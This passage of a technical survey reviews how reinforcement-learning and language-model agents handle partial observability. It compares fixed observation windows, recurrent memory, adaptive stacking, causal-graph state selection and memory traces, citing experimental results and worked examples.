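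### Cars the agent has never driven

Grooten, MacAlpine and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC*, give a clearer example of too little data. They trained agents to race in Gran Turismo 7, a driving simulator with about 500 cars, using the 80 per cent of cars with the most ordinary specifications, then tested them on all the cars. One agent received only current observations, another also received recent observations and actions, and a third received the car's properties, such as its mass and width, instead of a history. A car's handling reveals these properties over time, so history can partly replace them.

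The figures are lap times divided by those of the game's built-in driver, so lower is better. A car that failed to finish counts as 2.

| Track | Cars | Current observation | With history | With the car's properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Valley | familiar | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.988 |
| Grand Valley | unseen | 1.064 | 1.083 | 1.135 |
| Nürburgring | familiar | 1.020 | 0.998 | 0.980 |
| Nürburgring | unseen | 1.175 | 1.120 | 1.118 |
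| Catalunya | familiar | 0.932 | 0.929 | 0.928 |
| Catalunya | unseen | 0.956 | 0.955 | 1.135 |

With familiar cars, agents with more information drove faster laps on every track. With unseen cars, the agent that was given the car's properties was the slowest of the three on two tracks. On Catalunya it completed a lap in 85 per cent of the unseen cars, while the agent with no information about the car completed one in all of them. The properties were accurate, but the informed agent's network had never trained on similar values and responded badly to them.

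History causes a milder version of the same problem. It helped with unseen cars on the long Nürburgring track, made almost no difference on Catalunya and may have hurt on Grand Valley, where the difference of 0.019 is about the size of the standard error. Each figure averages three training runs.

### Agents built on language models

A language model that operates a website also has a window, but the designer can lengthen it without any training by putting more past pages into the prompt. This removes most of the need for extra data, although the model still has to make use of what it reads.

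Enomoto, Obara and colleagues (2026), in *Read More, Think More*, tested such agents on 330 office tasks, such as filling in forms and ordering items, with at most 15 steps each. The agents saw a compact text description of the current page, along with 0, 4 or 9 earlier ones. The experiment covered nine combinations of model and reasoning effort, all with models from 2025. These are the averages over the nine, with input sizes for one of the models, GPT-5.1:

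| Past pages in the prompt | Average success rate | Input tokens per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.6% | 6,720 |
| 4 | 44.4% | 26,184 |
| 9 | 44.8% | 39,011 |
| 9, changes only | 44.3% | 13,670 |

Four past pages bring nearly all of the gain. For a single model, the typical improvement of three or four percentage points is about as large as chance variation over 330 tasks. But all nine combinations beat the no-history agent with four past pages and again with nine, which is unlikely to happen by chance. Recording only what changed from page to page keeps most of the benefit with a third of the tokens.

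Longer windows can help partly because an agent without history cannot tell that it has just tried an action. Enomoto and colleagues found that agents with more history repeated their previous action less often, especially when they did little reasoning before acting. Gemini 2.5 Flash with a small reasoning budget gained the most, from 28.5 to 39.4 per cent.

Having the past in the prompt does not guarantee that a model will use it well. *MNIST-PRO* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on identifying a handwritten digit through a small movable window. Models that kept every earlier view often answered too soon. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, answered after 4.5 steps on average and was right 38 per cent of the time. With only the current view and its own written notes, it took 7.2 steps and was right 56 per cent of the time. Several other models did better with the earlier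 images, and the notes are also a form of memory, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of window length.

In a second experiment, which isolates the problem better, Toh and colleagues pasted the views an agent had collected into one picture at the correct positions and asked the same model for the digit. Claude 5 Fable's accuracy rose from 47 to 74 per cent. The model already had all of these views and a record of its moves, but could not assemble them itself.

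### A window that held enough and still did not help

In reinforcement learning, a biased value estimate can make a sufficient window useless. *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability*, by Idil Gözel, contains the most precise demonstration, a control problem simple enough to solve with exact formulas. It has two variables. The agent observes v and tries to keep it near zero with a push u. A hidden force z also pushes v:

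dv/dt = z + u

dz/dt = −z − 0.3v + random noise

The agent incurs a penalty of v² + u² per unit of time, so a large v and a hard push both increase the penalty. The agent chooses a new push every 0.05 time units. The hidden force typically persists for about one time unit, or 20 steps.

The best policy with the complete history estimates z from past observations and has an average cost of 0.1989. The best memoryless policy of the form u = −kv has a gain k of 1.649 and a cost of 0.2196, which is 10.4 per cent higher. Doing nothing has a cost of 1, so the information missing from a single observation would lower the cost very little here.

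The learner's critic estimates future cost from v, and its actor adjusts k to reduce that estimate. The critic uses TD(0), so it bootstraps after every step, and it fits a curve of the form a + bv + θv², which is the correct shape for this problem. According to Gözel's calculation, learning settles at a gain of 24.79 and a cost of 0.2964, which is 35 per cent above that of the best memoryless policy. At this gain, the agent holds v almost exactly at zero by cancelling nearly all of the hidden force. The best memoryless policy saves effort by letting v drift a little.

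The error comes from the critic's curvature, θ. When v is large, z has usually been pushing it up and is usually still doing so. At the best memoryless gain, this push almost balances the agent's correction, so on average v hardly changes in the next step. In the critic's training data, v² shrinks by less than 1 per cent per step. Bootstrapping compounds this rate over all later steps, as if a large v would stay large for a long time. In reality, the push from z fades after about 20 steps and the agent's correction brings v back down.

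As a result, θ is 16.7. Gözel puts the true value at 1.11, using an approximation that ignores how v and z tend to rise together. A direct calculation that accounts for this tendency gives about 3, so the critic's estimate is far too high either way.

The actor compares the effort of pushing harder, which is proportional to k, with the benefit the critic predicts, which is nearly proportional to θ. At the best memoryless gain these are about 1.6 and 16.6, so pushing harder appears worthwhile. The two balance only when the gain reaches 24.79. Six simulated learners started at the best memoryless gain, and all moved away from it. After 1.2 million steps their gains were about 4.8 and still rising.

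Bias in the critic explains this. Missing information cannot be the cause because a good memoryless policy exists and the critic can represent the right kind of curve. Missing data cannot be the cause because the formulas use exact long-run averages instead of a finite sample. A critic that also sees z does not have this bias, and with that critic the actor stays at the best memoryless gain.

### Looking further ahead instead of further back

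A learner with a higher λ uses more real costs before it bootstraps, so its estimates reflect the fading of the force. The next table gives the resting points Gözel calculated for a memoryless agent. The look-ahead is the average number of real costs the learner uses.

| λ | Look-ahead (steps) | Cost at the resting point | Above the best memoryless policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.2964 | 35% |
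| 0.9 | 10 | 0.2921 | 33% |
| 0.984 | 54 | 0.2699 | 23% |
| 0.99 | 80 | 0.2229 | 1.5% |
| 0.999 | 286 | 0.2198 | 0.1% |

Nearly all the improvement comes between λ = 0.98 and λ = 0.99, where the look-ahead becomes two to three times as long as the hidden force lasts. The popular setting of 0.95 gives a shorter look-ahead than that. Gözel's formulas predict that λ = 0.97 would leave an excess cost of 3.9 per cent instead of 29.6 per cent if the hidden force faded twice as fast, but no experiment has tested this. When λ is close to 1, the learner needs more data, because long sums of real rewards vary more from one attempt to the next.

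Gözel then trained neural networks on the same problem with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used actor-critic algorithm. Some agents saw only the current v and others a stack of the last 32 values, which spans 1.6 time units. Each setting had five runs of 10 million steps. These are the median costs:

| λ | Formula for a memoryless agent | PPO, current value only | PPO, 32 stacked values |
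|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.292 | 0.318 | 0.317 |
| 0.99 | 0.223 | 0.234 | 0.227 |

Stacking made no difference at λ = 0.9, and raising λ to 0.99 largely fixed the problem for agents with and without stacking. No run beat the best memoryless policy's 0.2196, although a stacked agent could in principle have come close to 0.1989.

The stack contained enough information to estimate the hidden force. It left out past actions, so random exploration adds noise to the estimate, but averaging over four steps reduces that noise to about 0.15, compared with a standard deviation of 0.55 for the force. One possible reason the networks did not use this information is that the force shows up only in the differences between successive values, which are about a tenth as large as the values themselves. Gözel did not test this explanation.

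Another possible cause was exploration. PPO normally reduces its random exploration as it learns, and Gözel had predicted in writing that agents would keep the good solution if exploration stayed constant. The prediction failed. With constant exploration, all five stacked agents at λ = 0.9 abandoned the good solution, while four of five at λ = 0.99 kept it. Varying the amount of exploration across two orders of magnitude also made no clear difference.

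Gözel lists several caveats:

- The formulas describe the average update, and there is no proof that actual learners converge to the resting point. At λ = 0.9, the PPO agents ended up with higher costs than the formulas predict.
- In three of the five runs with constant exploration at λ = 0.9, the gain rose, became unstable and fell to roughly zero. The theory does not explain this.
- The experiments cover one family of environments, one algorithm and one public implementation.
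- An earlier implementation, written for the project, gave the opposite result on stacking. At λ = 0.9, its stacked agents reached the best memoryless policy within 4 million steps.

The two implementations differed in network initialization, optimizer settings and observation rescaling, and Gözel has not established which difference mattered. Rescaling is a natural candidate if the signal in the stack is faint. The experiments show that a window can be long enough and still not help, and that changing λ is a separate remedy worth trying before lengthening the window again. Because their results conflict, they do not show that stacking is useless against this kind of bias.

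### Copying the previous action

Longer histories can also harm agents trained without bootstrapping. In imitation learning, an agent learns from recordings of an expert instead of from rewards. The simplest method, behavioural cloning, trains a network to predict the expert's action from the expert's observations. When the input contains several observations, the network can often infer the expert's previous action, because successive images show, for example, whether a car was braking. Experts tend to continue what they are doing, so the previous action predicts the next one very well.

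Suppose a driver goes on green and brakes on red, and the light changes on average once every 20 steps. The network recognizes the colour of the light correctly 90 per cent of the time. A network that relies on the light alone predicts the driver's action with 90 per cent accuracy, while one that simply repeats the previous action achieves 95 per cent. Combining the two doesn't help. If the driver was going and the light now looks red, the probability that the driver brakes is

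(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.32

The most accurate prediction is still "go", so the best predictor ignores the light. When this network drives the car, the previous action is its own, so it keeps repeating that action. If it starts by going, it drives through every red light.

In the recordings, the previous action was good evidence about the light because a driver who could see the light had chosen it, but the agent's own previous action is not. More recordings of the same kind would not help, since copying the previous action would remain the best prediction. The cause is a bias in the training objective, which rewards accurate prediction in the expert's situations instead of good driving in the situations the agent encounters. An agent that learns by trial and error is less exposed to this problem because it trains on the situations its own actions create.

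In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) added the expert's previous action to the input in simulated control tasks and Atari games. The resulting agents predicted held-out expert actions well but performed worse when they acted for themselves. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) called such agents copycats in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, and found the same failure in simulated robots that needed past observations because their current ones were incomplete. Removing the history takes away information these robots need, but keeping it encourages them to copy the previous action.

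Researchers have proposed several remedies:

- De Haan and colleagues train one network to work with many different subsets of the input variables. They then find the right subset by asking the expert about situations where the candidates disagree, or by letting the candidates act and comparing their rewards.
- Wen and colleagues train a second network to recover the previous action from the first network's internal features, and train the first network to prevent this. The features keep whatever the previous action has in common with the next one.
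- A follow-up by some of the same researchers in 2021 gives more weight to the moments when the expert changes action. In the driving example, counting each change 19 times makes changing and continuing equally common. When the light looks red, the probability of braking is then 0.9 whatever the driver did before, and the network follows the light.
- An expert can label the situations that the agent itself gets into. Recordings would then include a car that is still going at a red light with "brake" as the correct action, and the previous action would stop being a reliable guide.

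The first and last of these need an expert or an environment to experiment with. The other two work with existing recordings, but reweighting assumes that changes in action mark the important moments, which is less clearly true for a robot arm whose movements vary continuously.

More recent imitation learners can fail in the opposite way, by depending too little on their past actions. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (Torne, Tang and colleagues, 2025) found that this often happened in diffusion policies, which generate a short sequence of actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers. The policies' performance still tended to fall as the window grew. Torne and colleagues trained them to predict their past actions as well as their future ones, which is nearly the reverse of Wen and colleagues' remedy. Combined with a more efficient way of training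 on long windows, this tripled the performance of long-window policies across ten simulated and real tasks.

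## Learned memory as an alternative to a fixed window

A fixed window keeps the most recent observations whether or not they matter. If the agent needs an observation from long ago, the window must also include everything since then. Other kinds of memory summarize the past or keep only selected parts of it, and most of them learn how to do so from the agent's rewards.

### The T-maze

The usual test of learned memory is the T-maze. In the simplest version in *Beyond Sliding Windows* (Nangue Tasse, Riemer and colleagues, 2025), the agent starts on a green or red cue square and passes through L grey squares to a blue junction. It earns a reward if it turns towards the goal that matches the cue. A window has to cover all L + 2 observations, but only the cue and the junction affect the right choice, so with 14 grey squares, 14 of the 16 observations are irrelevant.

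The agent does not have to navigate in this version, so very few different windows occur. In a harder version, the agent has to find the cue itself and may wander in the corridor for any number of steps, so no finite window is certain to include the cue. Two observations, the cue and the current one, are still enough.

### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network carries a summary from step to step as a fixed-length list of numbers, and it learns how to update this summary. In principle, the summary can hold the cue for any number of steps.

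Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, gave DQN such a memory by replacing one of its layers with an LSTM, a recurrent layer whose learned gates control what it stores and erases. They showed the network one frame at a time and tested it on the flickering Atari games described earlier, where about half the screens are blank.

In flickering Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, the recurrent agent averaged 12.1 and an agent with stacked frames averaged −9.9. Even with ten frames, the stacking agent struggled to score above zero. Ten frames include at least two visible ones 99 per cent of the time, so the agent probably had most of the information it needed but failed to learn how to use it.

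Pong was an exception. The recurrent agent scored higher than the stacking agent in only four of the ten flickering games, and most of the differences were small compared with the spread of scores. It did significantly better in two of nine ordinary games and worse in one. Hausknecht and Stone concluded that recurrence has no systematic advantage over stacking when both have the same length of history. *Finite-Time Convergence and Regret Guarantees for Neural Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs* (2026) still describes frame stacking as competitive on partially observable benchmarks, although the evidence it cites dates from 2015 and 2023.

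The recurrent agent coped better than the ten-frame agent when conditions changed after training. Hausknecht and Stone trained both on Pong with half the screens blank, then tested them with more of the screens visible. The recurrent agent's score kept rising, while the ten-frame agent's score peaked when about half the screens were visible and then fell. This was probably because only about one in 1,024 training stacks had all ten frames visible, so complete stacks were unfamiliar to the ten-frame agent.

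### How training brings the window back

To learn to store the cue, a recurrent network has to connect an error at the junction with what it did many steps earlier. The standard method, backpropagation through time, works backwards from the error through every step in between. It needs the intermediate results of all those steps, so the memory and computation it uses grow with their number. Designers therefore usually cut it off after a fixed number of steps, which is called truncation.

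Hausknecht and Stone truncated backpropagation after ten steps and reset the network's memory to zero at the start of each training sequence. If the cue comes more than ten steps before the junction, no training sequence contains both, so the network gets no training signal to store the cue. The truncation length then limits learning much as the window length k does. A network can sometimes apply what it learned on short sequences to longer ones, but the training doesn't ensure this.

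Hausknecht and Stone's timings, from 2015 hardware, show where the cost falls:

| Network | Backward pass, for training (ms) | Forward pass, for acting (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| One frame, no memory | 8.8 | 2.0 |
| Ten stacked frames, no memory | 26.7 | 9.0 |
| Recurrent, one frame, 10 training steps | 77.3 | 2.5 |
| Recurrent, one frame, 30 training steps | 204.5 | 2.5 |

For the same ten frames of history, the recurrent network acts more than three times as fast as the stacking network but takes about three times as long to train.

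Nangue Tasse and colleagues point out a further difficulty for agents that keep learning as they act. The network's memory was computed with the weights it had at the time, so after an update the same numbers may mean something else. The agent then has to recompute the memory from past observations, which requires storing a window of them.

The error signal can also fade over long training sequences. If each step multiplies it by 0.95, only 2 per cent is left after 75 steps. Bhethanabhotla, Gavves and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories*, use update matrices that preserve the length of the memory vector, so repeated multiplication neither shrinks nor inflates it. They tested these networks on seven tasks, including a T-maze with a corridor of 75 squares. In environments such as RockSample and the survival game Craftax, their agents earned up to two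 or three times as much reward as standard recurrent agents, one of which used the lambda discrepancy as a training signal for its memory. The method makes long training sequences more useful but does not reduce the computation they need.

### Old observations that linger

A window discards each observation after k steps, which can be an advantage. *POPGym Arcade* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) introduces pairs of games that have the same rules, but one game in each pair shows the full state on screen and the other hides part of it. An agent needs no memory in the fully visible version, so any effect of memory there is a side effect.

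Wang and colleagues measured how much a small change to each past observation would alter a trained agent's value estimates. Recurrent agents relied on observations from throughout the episode even when the current screen showed the full state and their networks had a connection that bypassed the memory. Two of the three recurrent designs also earned less reward in the fully visible games than a network without memory. Memory did not always make up for hidden information either. The most successful design earned between 0.91 and 0.94 in the fully visible versions of a navigation game, but only between 0.32 and 0.44 when part of the state was hidden.

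Relying on old observations does little harm while they look like the training data. To test the effect of unfamiliar observations, Wang and colleagues recorded an episode, added random noise to one observation and recomputed the agent's later decisions. In one case the noise still changed the preferred action 50 steps later. In another, the estimated value had turned negative after 100 steps, although the action stayed the same.

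A stack of four observations would have dropped the noisy one after four steps. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest that stacking agents may be harder to disturb, but they did not test any. They call the noise experiment a proof of concept, and it covers one recurrent design on one simple task. It does reveal a weakness that scores on familiar data would not show.

### Choosing which observation to drop

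Adaptive Stacking, the method of Nangue Tasse and colleagues, keeps a stack of k actual observations but lets the agent decide which one to discard. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action Aₜ and a memory action Iₜ, the position in the stack to empty:

Sₜ₊₁ = push(pop(Sₜ, Iₜ), Oₜ₊₁)

The operation "pop" removes the chosen entry and "push" adds the new observation. A fixed window is the special case in which the agent always removes the oldest entry. With a corridor of three grey squares and a stack of two, the contents are as follows, if the agent has learned to keep the cue:

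| Step | New observation | Fixed window | Adaptive stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | green | green, green | green, green |
| 1 | grey | green, grey | green, grey |
| 2 | grey | grey, grey | green, grey |
| 3 | grey | grey, grey | green, grey |
| 4 | blue | grey, blue | green, blue |

The agent learns to choose its action and its memory action from the same reward. In Q-learning, for example, the table has an entry for every combination of stack, action and memory action.

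Let κ be the smallest stack size that lets some policy do as well as the best policy that uses the full history. In the T-maze, κ is 2 however long the corridor is. Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove two results about stacks of size κ or larger.

If a learner that uses complete returns finds an optimal policy with a long enough fixed window, it also finds one with an adaptive stack of κ observations. The proof assumes that the learner finds the best policy for any memory length. This is a strong assumption, since complete returns did not guarantee it in Pendrith and McGarity's two-decision problem.

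The other result, for learners that bootstrap, requires all histories that lead to the same stack to have the same value, which is close to Majeed and Hutter's condition for Q-learning. Nangue Tasse and colleagues think many tasks that reward the agent only for reaching a goal meet this condition, including their T-mazes. But taken literally, it fails in the T-maze whenever γ is below 1. The stack (green, grey) occurs on all three corridor squares in the table, and with γ = 0.9 their true values are 0.73, 0.81 and 0.9. The agent can still act optimally, because keeping the cue is the right choice on all three. The theorem's condition is therefore stricter than the task requires, and the structure of the task explains the good results in the T-maze better than the theorem does.

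With Q-learning over a million steps, an adaptive stack of two matched the returns of a fixed window long enough to hold the cue, and it clearly beat a fixed window of two in long mazes. The same was true of agents trained with PPO, using feedforward, recurrent or transformer networks. Nangue Tasse and colleagues also trained agents on a maze of length 16 and tested them on one of length 1,000,000. Agents with a fixed window of 16 failed, as they had to, because the cue had left the window long before the junction. The adaptive agents always chose correctly, which shows that they had learned a rule that does not depend on the corridor's length.

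In a simulated robot-arm task, the goal moves every 50 steps and is visible for only two steps after each move. The task does not meet the condition for bootstrapping, but an adaptive stack of 4 observations still did better than a fixed window of 50.

An agent can be slow to learn what to keep. If it has a stack of two and discards entries at random, it carries the cue through 14 grey squares in only about one in 16,000 episodes, and it learns nothing about the cue's value from the others. Nangue Tasse and colleagues found that learning what to remember became harder as the corridor grew and easier as the stack grew. The designer also has to choose the stack's size, which the researchers set to the known κ in their main comparisons.

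The method suits tasks in which a few observations matter a great deal. It suits the tiger problem less well, because each report adds only a little evidence and a small stack cannot hold many reports.

### The smallest state is not the easiest to learn from

An observation can contain much that the agent need not remember. Suau and colleagues describe a warehouse robot that collects items before their orders expire. To estimate how long an order has been open, the robot has to remember when the item appeared. It need not remember its own position, which it uses only to decide where to go now. In a standard recurrent network, everything that informs the current decision also enters the memory. Suau and colleagues instead gave the recurrent part only selected variables and passed the complete observation through a separate network without memory. Their agents learned faster and performed better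 than standard recurrent agents.

In that example the designer guesses which variables to remember. Xu, Maasch and Gan (2026) derive them from a causal graph in *From Causal Graphs to Markovian States*. A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly influences, including those at later time steps. Their procedure works backwards from the end of the task. At each step the state must contain the variables that directly affect the reward, those that directly affect new entries in the next state, and any older variable that a later state will need.

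Suppose a patient's reward depends on current blood pressure. Blood pressure depends on its previous value and on the salt the patient ate two steps earlier, and salt intake is random. The state then consists of the current blood pressure and the two most recent salt readings. The newest salt reading does not affect the next blood pressure, but it will affect the one after that. If the record has ten measurements per step, a window of two steps contains 20 numbers, but the state consists of only three of them.

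Xu and colleagues prove that the resulting state has the Markov property and preserves the optimal actions. The state is also minimal, meaning that removing any variable makes it fail in at least one environment that fits the graph. The theorem requires a complete and correct graph, with no unrecorded variable that influences several recorded ones. The tiger problem violates this requirement because the tiger's unrecorded location affects every report. Learning such a graph from data involves testing conditional independence, which has all the difficulties described earlier.

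The minimal state did not help neural networks learn. Xu and colleagues trained agents for 500,000 episodes in random environments with ten variables per step and dependencies reaching back 5 or 10 steps. In three of the four settings, agents with the minimal state did worse than agents with the full window. Both inputs contain everything an optimal policy needs, so the difference must come from learning. They suggest that redundant variables help a network estimate values from limited data, and they found that networks with the minimal state tended to overfit early samples.

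Their alternative, Multi-Order State Exposure (MOSE), gives the network histories of every length from 1 to W and lets it learn which entries to use:

1. The network turns each variable at each time step into a vector and combines these vectors into a summary of the current history.
2. It scores every entry against this summary and keeps those that exceed a learned threshold.
3. It sets the other entries to zero and passes the result on, with a list of which entries it kept, so that a removed value does not look like a measured zero.

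Training starts with every entry included, and the selection changes along with the value estimates. A variant, Causal MOSE, always keeps the variables in the minimal state.

MOSE did better than both the minimal state and the fixed windows in all four synthetic settings, and Causal MOSE did better still. A graph can therefore be useful for identifying what the agent must keep, even though learning is harder when the agent keeps nothing else.

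The Atari evidence is thinner. Xu and colleagues added MOSE to R2D2, a recurrent agent, so that it selected from the network's past memories instead of past screens. After two million training steps, the average scores were:

| Game | R2D2 | With MOSE | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| BattleZone | 12,435 ± 1,009 | 15,640 ± 5,410 | 25.8% |
| Krull | 5,557 ± 889 | 7,483 ± 78 | 34.7% |

The gain in BattleZone is smaller than the variation in MOSE's scores, and two games are too few to show a general improvement. Xu and colleagues suggest that a recurrent network's latest memory may leave out information that its earlier memories contain. If so, a recurrent memory is not necessarily a Markov state either.

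### Averages that fade

Eberhard, Muehlebach and Vernade (2025), in *Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Memory Traces*, study a memory that needs no training. A memory trace is a running average in which old observations gradually fade:

zₜ = d × zₜ₋₁ + (1 − d) × Oₜ

In the trace, an observation from n steps ago has weight (1 − d)dⁿ, where the decay factor d is between 0 and 1. If there are four possible colours, each observation is a list of four numbers, with a 1 for the colour the agent sees and 0 for the others. The trace is then also a list of four numbers, however long the history is.

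In a T-maze where the agent sees the cue 15 steps before the junction, a decay factor of 0.5 leaves the cue with a weight of 0.000015 at the junction. A factor of 15/16 preserves the cue best, leaving a weight of 0.024, about 1,500 times as much. At that factor, the current observation has a weight of only 0.06, so Eberhard and colleagues also give the agent the current observation separately.

A trace can also reveal motion. If a ball has been moving at constant velocity v for a long time, the trace of its position lags behind the current position by v × d/(1 − d). With d = 0.5, the lag is v. After a bounce, the lag takes several steps to adjust to the new velocity.

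A trace need not lose any information. Eberhard and colleagues prove that if d is a fraction such as 15/16 and each observation has its own position in the list, two different finite histories never produce the same trace. But different histories can have very similar traces. With d = 0.5, two histories that share their last ten observations have traces at most 0.0014 apart. To treat them differently, the agent needs a value function that changes steeply, and steep functions take more data to learn.

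Eberhard and colleagues compared the amount of data that traces and windows need by measuring how many different value functions the learner has to choose between. When d is below one half, the two are equivalent up to constant factors. Any window has a trace that does as well at a similar cost. When d is larger, traces can be far cheaper. In a T-maze that needs a window of k observations, with m possible observations, the measure grows in proportion to mᵏ for windows and at most kᵐ⁻¹ for traces:

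| Window length needed | Windows, 4 possible observations | Traces, 4 possible observations |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 65,536 | 512 |
| 16 | 4.3 billion | 4,096 |
| 32 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 32,768 |

These figures leave out constant factors, which are large for traces. The provable saving from slow fading also depends on having few possible observations. With 100 possible observations and a window of 16, there is no such saving, because the figure is 16⁹⁹ for traces and only 100¹⁶ for windows. The theorem also counts every conceivable window, although very few occur in a simple T-maze. It covers estimating the value of a fixed policy from recorded data, not finding a better policy.

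One experiment used a random walk over 1,001 positions grouped into 11 zones. The agent observes the correct zone half the time and a random zone otherwise. A table over windows of length k has 11ᵏ entries, or 1,331 for a window of three, while a weighted sum of the trace's entries has 11 weights. Traces gave clearly better value estimates than windows. Slow fading helps here because it averages out the noise, as long as the hidden state changes slowly. If the state changes quickly, old observations are misleading, and faster fading (a smaller d) works better.

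In the other experiment, agents learned the T-maze with PPO. When the corridor was long, agents given the current observation and a trace did better than agents given stacked frames, even though the stack was long enough to include the cue. However, Eberhard and colleagues set the decay factor from the corridor's length, which a designer would not normally know.

### What linear memories can represent

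A memory trace is the simplest case of a linear recurrent network, which multiplies its memory by a matrix at each step and adds an encoding of the new observation. In *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) examined how closely such a network can approximate the belief, which is a Markov state for any POMDP. Bayes' rule is not linear in general, but if each hidden state has only one possible successor, a linear memory can track the logarithms of the belief exactly.

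In the tiger problem, the tiger stays where it is while the agent listens, so each report of "left" adds 1.73 to the log-odds that the tiger is on the left, and each report of "right" subtracts 1.73. The agent needs to remember only this number, but no fixed window of past observations is enough to compute it.

If the hidden state occasionally jumps at random, with a probability proportional to a small number ε, a slightly different linear memory identifies the current state with an error rate on the order of ε log(1/ε), the best rate any method can achieve. Like a memory trace, it keeps a fading average, but of the evidence for each hidden state instead of the raw observations. Zhao and colleagues construct these memories from the rules of the environment, so their theorems prove that a good memory exists, not that training will find it.

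### Choosing between them

The methods differ most in what the designer has to know beforehand:

| Memory | What the designer must supply | Cost | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed window | How far back the relevant past reaches | Grows with the window, and for a transformer's attention with its square | A Markov state if the window is long enough; otherwise bounds on the loss in some environments |
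| Recurrent network | How many steps to train through | Cheap to act with; training cost grows with the number of steps | A good memory exists in some environments; training may not find it |
| Adaptive stack | How many observations matter at once | Grows with this number, not with the time between them | An optimal policy under strong conditions |
| MOSE | The longest relevant delay, and a causal graph for Causal MOSE | Reads the full window and adds a selection step | None for the learned selection; a Markov state for the variables from a correct graph |
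| Memory trace | A decay factor | Very small and constant | Different histories stay distinct; limits on the data needed to evaluate a fixed policy |

For a task like the T-maze, where one old observation matters, an adaptive stack or a trace takes much less computation than a window. For noisy sensors, a trace or a recurrent network can combine more evidence than a short stack can hold. MOSE saves no computation, because it reads the whole window before discarding anything, but it may help a network learn from a window that is longer than necessary. With any of these memories, a learner with a biased value estimate may still fail to use what it remembers, as Gözel found for a sufficient window.

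Learned memories also make the Markov property harder to check. A fixed stack of past observations is built the same way throughout training, so a designer can test it on recorded data before training starts. A recurrent network's memory is a list of continuous numbers, so the Shah–Peters theorem applies fully. The meaning of those numbers also changes whenever the weights do, so a test result for one set of weights does not carry over to the next. An adaptive stack contains only real observations, but the current policy affects which ones it keeps, so its test results also go out of date as the policy changes.
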